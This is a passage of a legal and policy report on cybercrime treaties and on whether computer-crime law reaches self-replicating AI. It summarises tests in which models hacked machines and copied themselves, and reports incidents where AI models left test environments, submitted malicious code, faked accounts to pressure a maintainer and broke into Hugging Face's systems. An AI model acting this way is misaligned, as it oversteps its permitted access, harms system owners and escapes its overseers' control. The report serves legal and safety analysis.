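Of the 59 states that had not reached this level by the end of 2025, 47 had some of the offences. The other 12 had none, or the office had no information about them. In 2013, 62 states were in this second group.

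Africa changed most, with the number of states that had the offences largely in place rising from six of 54 in 2013 to 34 in 2025. In Asia the number rose from 13 to 21 of 42, and in Europe all but two states now have them. The treaty probably contributed, because the office estimates that 164 states, twice the number of parties, have used it as a guide or at least borrowed from its structure or concepts. But the office promotes the treaty, and it made the judgement about which states had drawn on it.

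The number of states rose by 64 in almost 13 years, or about five a year. At that pace, the remaining 59 would need roughly twelve more years, and the last would pass its law around the end of 2037.

That projection is rough, mainly because the pace has been uneven. The Council of Europe's edition of early 2022 already had 128 states. The next edition added two and the one after that added one, and the total grew by only six in almost four years. At that slower pace, the remaining states would need nearly forty years. Every edition since 2022 still says that reform has sped up significantly since 2018, but that was true only until the beginning of 2022.

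Some of the increase in the fastest years may not come from new laws. Between February 2020 and January 2022 the total rose by 22, but the number of European states listed as having investigative powers fell from 39 to 37. Two European countries are unlikely to have abolished such powers. The office more likely revised its assessment of those countries, and it may have reassessed other countries' offences at the same time.

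The remaining states may also be slower than those that have already acted. By the end of 2025, 187 states had carried out a reform or had one under way. Only six had not started, but finishing is difficult. The Council of Europe summary for 2024 mentions draft laws that had been pending for years and governments that lacked the capacity to apply new laws. The Philippines took eleven years to get from its first working group to the Act of 2012, even though ILOVEYOU had already shown the need for such a law.

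Many of the 59 states may already punish the release of a worm. A state that has an offence of damaging data but lacks those on forgery, fraud and copyright would count as only partly covered, although it could prosecute the release of a worm like ILOVEYOU. Conversely, a state can have "most" of the articles but lack the one on damaging data. The office also warns that its 134 states do not necessarily comply fully even with the articles it has counted.

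*Cybercrime legislation worldwide*, from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), counts 156 countries that have enacted cybercrime legislation, or 80 percent. That is 25 fewer than the 181 states that the Council of Europe credits with at least some of the offences, even though UNCTAD's test seems easier to meet. UNCTAD also gives Europe 91 percent, whereas the Council found relevant offences in all 48 European states. UNCTAD may lack information on some countries or have older data. The two counts suggest that somewhere between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the world's states could charge somebody with releasing a destructive worm.

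Fewer states have given their investigators suitable powers. These let police search computers, collect traffic data, intercept messages, and order providers to preserve data or hand it over. By December 2025, 104 states had these powers largely in place, 30 fewer than had the offences. In Asia, 12 of 42 states did, one fewer than in 2018. Other states rely on general search and seizure rules, which were mostly written for searching houses and seizing paper. Some governments hesitate to adopt special powers because their police could not yet use them.

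In the ILOVEYOU case, investigators may have lost the computer as evidence because releasing malware was not a crime. A country that has the offence but lacks the investigative powers could also lose evidence, for instance if a provider routinely deletes its logs before a warrant arrives. Counting the countries that have the offence therefore overstates how many could convict the author of a worm.

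### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

A second treaty could bring in the large countries that have stayed out of the first. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. At the ceremony, 72 states signed it, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The Philippines was among the first to sign.

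The list of signatories has since grown to 96, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, published on 4 December 2026. That figure apparently includes the European Union. Fourteen of the signatures came in September 2026, including those of India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. China and Russia had already signed in Hanoi. The United States, which belongs to the Budapest Convention, has not signed.

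A signature only expresses an intention, and a state becomes bound when it ratifies, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty is not yet in force, because it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and only three states have ratified it. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Qatar in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still did not take effect until July 2004.

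The UN treaty's first five offences, in Articles 7 to 11, closely follow Articles 2 to 6 of the Budapest Convention: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, and misuse of devices. All five again require intent. The next offences are forgery, theft and fraud by computer, sexual abuse material involving children, the grooming of children, and money laundering. It is also the first global treaty against spreading intimate images without consent, as TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025) noted. The treaty has its own duty to extradite or prosecute and a 24-hour network of contact points.

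The UN treaty therefore expands membership more than it expands the law on malware. Sixteen of the 33 countries on McConnell's list have not joined the Budapest Convention, but eight of those have signed the UN treaty, including Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Vietnam. China, India and Russia already have laws against spreading malicious programs. Their new duty under the treaty would be to extradite a suspect or consider prosecuting him when another party asks.

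The three ratifications so far suggest that this duty will have gaps. Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only where it causes serious harm, and will treat minor cases of making or distributing malicious programs as something less than a crime. A worm that wastes ten minutes each for many people might not count as causing serious harm. Vietnam accepts the treaty as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. Qatar has rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images on grounds of Islamic law and national values. Like the Budapest Convention, the treaty expressly allows the narrower definitions that Azerbaijan chose, so dual criminality could still fail between two members.

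### The objections to the UN treaty

Human-rights groups and technology companies object more to the treaty's rules on evidence than to its list of offences. The treaty obliges its members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious" crime, defined as one for which the country's own law allows a sentence of four years or more, whether or not it involves hacking. Online libel in the Philippines would qualify, since a court there sentenced Maria Ressa to up to six years for it. Critics fear that governments will use the treaty to obtain data about journalists, dissidents or gay people in other countries, and that security researchers will face charges for their ordinary work.

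Supporters answer that the treaty contains safeguards. An article on human rights rules out any reading of the treaty that would permit the suppression of free expression or peaceful assembly. A country may refuse a request if it has good grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish somebody for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, and may usually refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law. An EU document on the website EU Monitor also defends the treaty as "aligned and compatible" with the Budapest Convention and with two older UN treaties on organized crime and corruption.

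The UN treaty is much narrower than Russia, which started the process, had wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* describes how the Russian government ended up with a treaty on hacking and fraud. Russia disagrees with parts of the text and plans to ratify it with reservations.

These answers are convincing for a dissident whose data is stored in a country willing to refuse the request. The safeguards allow refusal but seldom require it, so they do little for someone whose data is stored in a country glad to help. Two such governments could cooperate without a treaty, but the new treaty would give them a routine procedure and make the request look respectable.

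The critics also want a say in how the treaty works once it is in force, but have not yet secured one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the future conference of member states. They disagree about how long outside groups may keep their accreditation as observers, when those groups may speak, and how far they may refer to the situation in particular countries. The talks have continued informally, and the groups concerned have received little information about them.

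Some governments already want to add offences through a supplementary protocol, which a UN meeting will consider in January 2027. China proposes to punish people who use AI to deliberately spread false information. It would also make companies liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using those services. Russia proposes a longer list, which includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. It also wants wider powers of electronic surveillance.

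The European Union wants evidence of a gap before anyone drafts a new offence, and would accept only narrow, computer-specific ones. Britain would ask first whether the Convention is insufficient, and then whether other treaties leave the gap open. Norway objects to new offences where using a computer does not change the nature, scale or impact of the act. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations.

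These replies are practical, but Russia's draft is also hard to reconcile with the principle of legality. Its catch-all provision covers other intentional unlawful acts committed by computer that cause substantial harm. This is even vaguer than the open-ended wording that the Philippine Congress dropped from its hacking law in June 2000.

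## Whether computer-crime laws cover AI that copies itself

The treaties and the national laws modelled on them punish people for what they do to other people's computers. These laws may not cover a self-replicating AI, meaning an AI system that can copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Such a system might copy itself only onto computers whose owners allow it, or it might do serious damage that no person intended. Prosecutors could then have no charge to bring, even with a good computer-crime law and better evidence than the investigators had in Manila.

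### What AI systems can already do

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. To replicate, a system has to get its weights, or those of another model, onto a computer with enough memory and start the software that runs them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, split this process into tasks for its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying server time.

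AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of the benchmark's 20 sets of tasks. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

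RepliBench did not test the whole process in one run, but the research group Palisade has since done so. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into another machine on an isolated network and install a working AI model there. They left refusals out of their success rates. This makes a large difference for some models:

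| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

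The two Qwen models, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. In a separate test, the smaller Qwen model started on a server in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. All the targets were easy, with one deliberate flaw each and no defences. In the laboratory, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 9 percent for the second copy in a chain and 6 percent for the third.

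Replication may soon be possible outside data centres too. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, estimated that small models would be able to carry out the whole replication process by the end of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two of the experiments. In one, the researchers ran a single model, slowly, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. In the other, they released an AI worm on a simulated network of eight devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but smaller models completed only individual steps.

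Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Even so, the small models had failed. These are fair criticisms of the forecast, which assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has some commercial interest in the conclusion. But GLM-5.2 did complete the task, and anyone can download it.

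All these tests measured what a model can do when told to replicate. There is less evidence on whether models would try it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a computing cluster. But AISI found that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

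### The elements of the offence

A typical computer-crime statute requires unauthorized access or damage, and a person who intended it or at least knew about it. The possible defendants are the developer who trained the model, the deployer who put it to work, and anyone who modified an open-weight model in between. The result depends on how the system spreads and on whether anyone meant it to:

| Element | A person releases an AI that breaks into computers | An AI copies itself onto rented servers | An AI breaks into computers and nobody intended it |
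|---|---|---|---|
| Access without permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage to data or a system | Usually | No | Usually |
| A person's intent or knowledge | Yes | Irrelevant, since nothing forbidden happened | No |
| Who could be charged | The deployer, and perhaps a modifier | Nobody, unless the money, account or weights were obtained illegally | Perhaps a reckless deployer, in some countries |

### A person releases an AI that breaks into computers

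If somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it with instructions to break into other people's machines and copy itself, the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers this as fully as it covered ILOVEYOU, provided that the person intends damage. The Act defines damage to include making a system less available, and a working AI model would take up much of an ordinary machine's memory. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs on the processors of the machines it has broken into.

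ILOVEYOU followed a fixed script, whereas an AI system chooses how to break into a computer, and its user may never learn which flaw it used. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the American law firm Alston & Bird, this is unlikely to help the user's defense, because the break-in is still a direct and foreseeable result of their instructions.

English law has long applied the same reasoning to crimes committed through other people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the case of a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she shared with their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder. The wife was an innocent agent, someone who carries out another person's crime without knowing it.

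The user's guilt is less certain if the system goes further than he wanted, say from a rival company's network into a hospital's. Krook would hold him responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he had foreseen it as possible. But this view relies on an English rule for accomplices that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent. Proving intent matters less for computer damage, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act has also covered recklessness since 2008.

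The person who releases the system may not be the one who prepared it. AISI notes that simple methods can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. Someone who adapts a model for breaking into computers and passes it on could be charged with misuse of devices, an offence in the Budapest Convention. Prosecutors would have to show that the person adapted it mainly for crime. They could plausibly do so for a model packaged with break-in tools, but not for one that merely no longer refuses requests, since security testers also want such models.

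The original developer faces the least risk of criminal liability. According to Just Security, complicity requires conscious participation in the crime, and conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. A company that publishes a general-purpose model has done neither, even if it knows some users will misuse it.

The Budapest Convention lets countries limit the offence of illegal access to intruders who get past a security measure. In a country that has done so, if an AI spread only across devices without passwords, that might not count as illegal access, and prosecutors would have to rely on the damage it caused.

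Prosecutors might find intent easier to prove than they did in Manila. In Palisade's test across four countries, each copy passed the original instructions to the next machine, so investigators of a real outbreak could find, on every infected computer, a plain statement of the system's task. But the instructions would not necessarily identify their author, just as the nickname "spyder" in the ILOVEYOU script did not.

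### An AI copies itself onto rented servers

An AI system that can pay for a server can copy itself without breaking into one. Suppose it opens an account with a cloud company, rents a server, installs a copy of itself and pays the monthly bill. The company has agreed to the use of its server, and nobody loses any data. There is no unauthorized access or damage, so it does not matter what anyone intended. Even the old Dutch offence of spreading self-replicating data would not have applied, because it required an intention to cause damage.

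This situation is realistic. The models in AISI's tests did best at getting money and computing power, which are also the steps of replication that hacking laws cover least.

Prosecutors would have to look at how the system got its money, its account and its weights. Laws such as the Philippine Access Devices Act cover paying with stolen card numbers. Opening an account under a false identity may be fraud or forgery. The weights of a closed model such as Claude are a trade secret, and copying them from Anthropic's servers would normally involve both unauthorized access and theft.

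None of this helps if the money was obtained legally, the name is real and the weights are public. The licence of an open-weight model generally lets anyone copy it. In some of Palisade's runs, the AI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, as any user may, instead of taking them from its own machine.

A cloud company could forbid self-copying systems in its terms of service, but breaking a contract is usually a civil matter. The US Supreme Court also narrowed the American Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that a person does not exceed authorized access by misusing information he is entitled to obtain.

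Whether this is a defect in the law is debatable. Companies routinely start copies of AI models on rented servers, and it is hard to say why the same act should be a crime when software does it. The cloud company can also switch off a rented server, whereas nobody could switch off thousands of television boxes in private homes. But the company must first know which customer's server to switch off, and by then the system may have rented servers from other companies in other countries. A law against damage also applies only after the copies have caused damage.

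### An AI copies itself and nobody intended it

*Operational Agency* (2026), a law review article, points out that an AI system can carry out a forbidden act, such as entering a protected computer, but cannot have a guilty mind. Krook considers a user who gives an AI system a lawful task, which the system pursues by committing a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and no court can try the system. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

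AI systems have already done harmful things that nobody told them to do. AISI (2026) reported in October that during a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

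That month, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards also escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) puts the number of actions at about 17,000 in under two days. No reports suggest that the models in either incident copied themselves, but a self-copying system that broke in by accident would raise the same legal question.

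Cohen and colleagues think a company in OpenAI's position could be liable. They rely on a paragraph of the American Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". In their view, switching off the safeguards of a capable hacking system that has some connection to the Internet could be reckless.

But in that paragraph recklessness applies only to the damage. The access must be intentional, and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Another paragraph covers damage caused without recklessness, but it also requires intentional access.

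Cohen and colleagues also cite United States v. Morris, the case of a graduate student whose worm spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. Robert Morris had not meant to do damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorized access. The ruling would help prosecutors against someone who deliberately releases a replicating AI and misjudges the consequences, as de Guzman says he did with ILOVEYOU, but not against a company that never meant its system to enter anyone's computer.

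In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent uses it on someone's behalf. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent logged in to Amazon accounts to shop for their owners. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. By this reasoning, a user who tells an agent to break into a computer has accessed it himself. But if he gives the agent a harmless task and it breaks in anyway, a court would have to find either that he accessed a computer he didn't know about or that nobody accessed it.

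Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that computer-crime laws could apply differently depending on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other computer. A copy running on a hijacked television box is not working through a user's device, so the *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruling offers little guidance on who would be responsible for it.

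The Ninth Circuit also urged caution before extending an anti-hacking statute to new technology, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). American judges are therefore unlikely to treat an accident as intentional access, though no court has yet ruled on criminal liability for an AI system that hacks on its own.

If the system had rented its servers instead, prosecutors could prove neither a forbidden act nor a guilty mind. Even if it had given false information to open the account, a fraud charge would require a person who meant to deceive.

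### Ways to fill in the mental element

Several computer-crime laws already accept recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, in place of intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act does so for damage and also treats a person who causes an act as having done it. But the person must still know that the act is unauthorized, so a company that did not expect its system to attack anyone would probably not be convicted, as in the United States.

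The Philippine Act of 2012 goes further, because its offence of damaging data covers recklessness and does not require intentional access first. If a developer in Manila knowingly took a serious risk with a hacking system that then escaped and destroyed data, prosecutors could charge the developer with this offence, while American prosecutors might have no equivalent charge. The Philippines, which had no suitable law for ILOVEYOU, may now be better prepared than the United States for an AI that escapes, although its courts have not tested this. The offence would still not cover a system that copied itself without damaging or altering any data.

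Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Alston & Bird applies this to companies that give a capable agent vague instructions and avoid learning how it carries them out. Earlier warnings also count against such a company, so the incidents of July 2026 made it harder for developers to call a later incident unforeseeable. Cohen and colleagues advise clients to record their risk assessments, which can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This advice could lead companies to improve their records more than their safeguards.

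Negligence requires even less, because a person can be negligent without noticing the risk. The American Clean Water Act punishes negligent pollution with up to a year in prison, and the Philippine Penal Code punishes some careless damage to property. Pollution is a reasonable comparison because a replicating AI would also be hard to recover once it escaped. But the standard of care is unsettled, since even OpenAI and Anthropic have misjudged their own test environments. A student experimenting at home could face prison for a mistake that experts also make.

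A company is usually criminally liable only if an employee is guilty. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, an American company's criminal liability depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". The Philippine Act of 2012 also punishes companies for poor supervision, but only if that failure let a person commit the offence for the company's benefit.

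Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act of 2007, by contrast, a company is guilty if its gross breach of a duty of care caused a death and the way its senior managers organized its activities was a substantial part of that breach. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any individual committed a crime. Legislators could write a similar offence for companies whose gross mismanagement lets an AI system escape.

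Laws can also punish a developer for failing to take precautions, whatever the system later does. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its preamble lists models copying themselves among these risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties.

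A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks restricts them only as much as those frameworks do. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication in 2026 from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up a release. Both laws also apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing, but Zhou and Freeman are worried about small models. Someone who cheaply removes a model's refusals is unlikely to count as a developer under either law.

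Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove any mental element. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be an offence based on intent. Krook's proposal would close most of the gap for accidents, but courts would also convict people who had done nothing unreasonable, which is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine than when it is prison.

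Civil law is easier to apply here, because a victim who sues for negligence need not prove intent. Alston & Bird notes that defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability solely because it acted autonomously. That covers all three groups of possible defendants, but a victim who wins damages will collect little from a defendant without money.

### The view that existing law is enough

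The American government has so far relied on existing offences. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates no new offence but tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* objects that the order treats AI agents as tools used by humans.

Defenders of this approach can answer that, for now, people train every model, start it, give it a task and decide which safeguards to leave on. Some experts called the break-in at Hugging Face a case of "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to switch the safeguards off. On this view, courts need only consider what those people knew and did, as in the Morris case. New offences would add little and might deter researchers who test dangerous systems to make them safer.

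This is convincing when a person releases a system to break into computers. It is also fairly convincing for large companies, which have known addresses, keep records and can pay damages. But finding the person responsible is not enough for a conviction. OpenAI publicly confirmed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, but American prosecutors would still have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access.

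The companies also had to identify themselves. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models as the cause only days later. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test records and found three more incidents, two of which the affected organizations had not noticed. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and disclosed it. Someone who runs a modified open-weight model at home may keep no such records and would have no reason to publish them.

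## National bills that would ban replicating or self-improving AI

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed banning dangerous AI systems before they do any damage, so that prosecutors would not have to find someone who intended the damage. But as of early December 2026, no country seems to have banned AI systems that copy themselves. The bills that come closest mainly target AI that improves itself or superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication, but it requires developers to manage the risk and does not ban replication itself.

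Self-improvement and replication are different abilities. An AI system improves itself if it helps to design or train a better successor, which it can do without leaving one company's data centre. A copy need not be better than the original. The Qwen model that copied itself from Canada to three other countries in Palisade's test gained no new abilities, so a law against self-improvement alone would not have covered it.

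### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either AI that surpasses human thinking in most fields or AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

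The first definition was wider three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

A second ban in the bill is more relevant to replication. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

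The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Replication is not among the five traits that press reports describe.

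The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public.

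That threshold probably leaves out the smaller Qwen model, which copied itself across four countries. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) the model reads. With 27 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Its developer, Alibaba, trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, has no such threshold, so it could apply to this model because it can hack.

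The penalties are much heavier than those in computer-crime law. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, even for an attempt, compared with five years if they had released ILOVEYOU from New York. The sponsors' summary likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

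The sponsors rely on diplomacy and export controls for other countries. They do not claim in their summary that an American court could try a developer for building superintelligence abroad.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

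In November, Casar called for a smaller "skinny bill" in the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the smaller bill still needs a definition of what it would ban.

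### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced his own bill five days after Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

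The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of their models. Independent auditors would work inside each company and report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

The summary does not list replication among the banned behaviours. The closest provision is a plan for controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the Internet. The omission is a little surprising because Khanna consulted Palisade, which ran the replication test, and two other AI safety organizations.

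The criminal penalties would apply to employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Stan's report gives no prison terms.

The offence of disabling safeguards fits OpenAI's July 2026 test, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show only that an employee had switched off a safeguard, not that anyone at OpenAI wanted access to Hugging Face's computers. But safety testers routinely switch off safeguards, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Unless the agency could authorize such tests, the bill would punish some of the people who look for dangerous abilities.

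Like Sanders and Casar, Khanna wants the government to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and to use targeted export controls against China and other adversaries.

### The British bill and the AI Threat Prevention Act

A British bill would also ban developing superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Pinsent Masons reported that one of the bill's sponsors argued that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that developing it in Britain would endanger the country's security. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

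The sponsor's case for the bill is about control of critical infrastructure and influence operations, and the sponsor does not mention copying. The case is also about systems built in Britain, but a replicating AI could arrive from abroad, as ILOVEYOU did in 2000, when the House of Commons had to shut down its e-mail. British prosecutors would then still depend on the Computer Misuse Act. The bill is unlikely to become law unless the government adopts it, because ministers control most of Parliament's timetable.

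On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry. According to the proposal, no federal law requires developers to evaluate an AI system's risks before release. The act would require independent safety tests before certain AI systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones. In its summary, the institute cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human controls as reasons for the law.

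A replicating AI could fall under the first or the last of these, but the summary does not mention replication. The institute had been more explicit in March 2025, when its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, "including those with self-improvement and self-replication capabilities". It also called for a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI systems.

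### American bills that would monitor or test

One American bill mentions replication, but it would fund research rather than ban anything. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes federal grants and a new programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The programme would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Detection methods would help prosecutors, who would have to recognize self-replication to enforce a ban on it.

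Similarly, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have a federal testing centre track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. The centre could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. These figures could be used to define terms like "greatly accelerate", which Sanders and Casar leave undefined.

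Two other bills concern the companies' precautions. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that would penalize companies up to 20 million dollars a day for failing to obey an emergency shutdown order. It generally covers systems built with more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing power, at companies earning at least 500 million dollars a year from them. A shutdown order would work well for a model that runs only in its developer's data centre, but it would do much less about copies on other people's machines, which the developer can't shut down.

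The other is a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would ban companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least a million dollars a day.

### Laws that already exist

The European Union's AI Act mentions self-copying only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not bind anyone. The Act's binding duties on systemic risk apply to any model that poses such a risk, and the law presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. They cover every company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules, whether on purpose or through negligence.

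The Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. It lists the ability to self-replicate among the features that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

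These rules would miss much of the problem. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies somebody else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A person can remove a model's refusals with far less. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an escape from a laboratory.

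California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user, but the act doesn't mention replication. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. ILOVEYOU probably wouldn't have met this threshold, because most of its cost was interrupted work.

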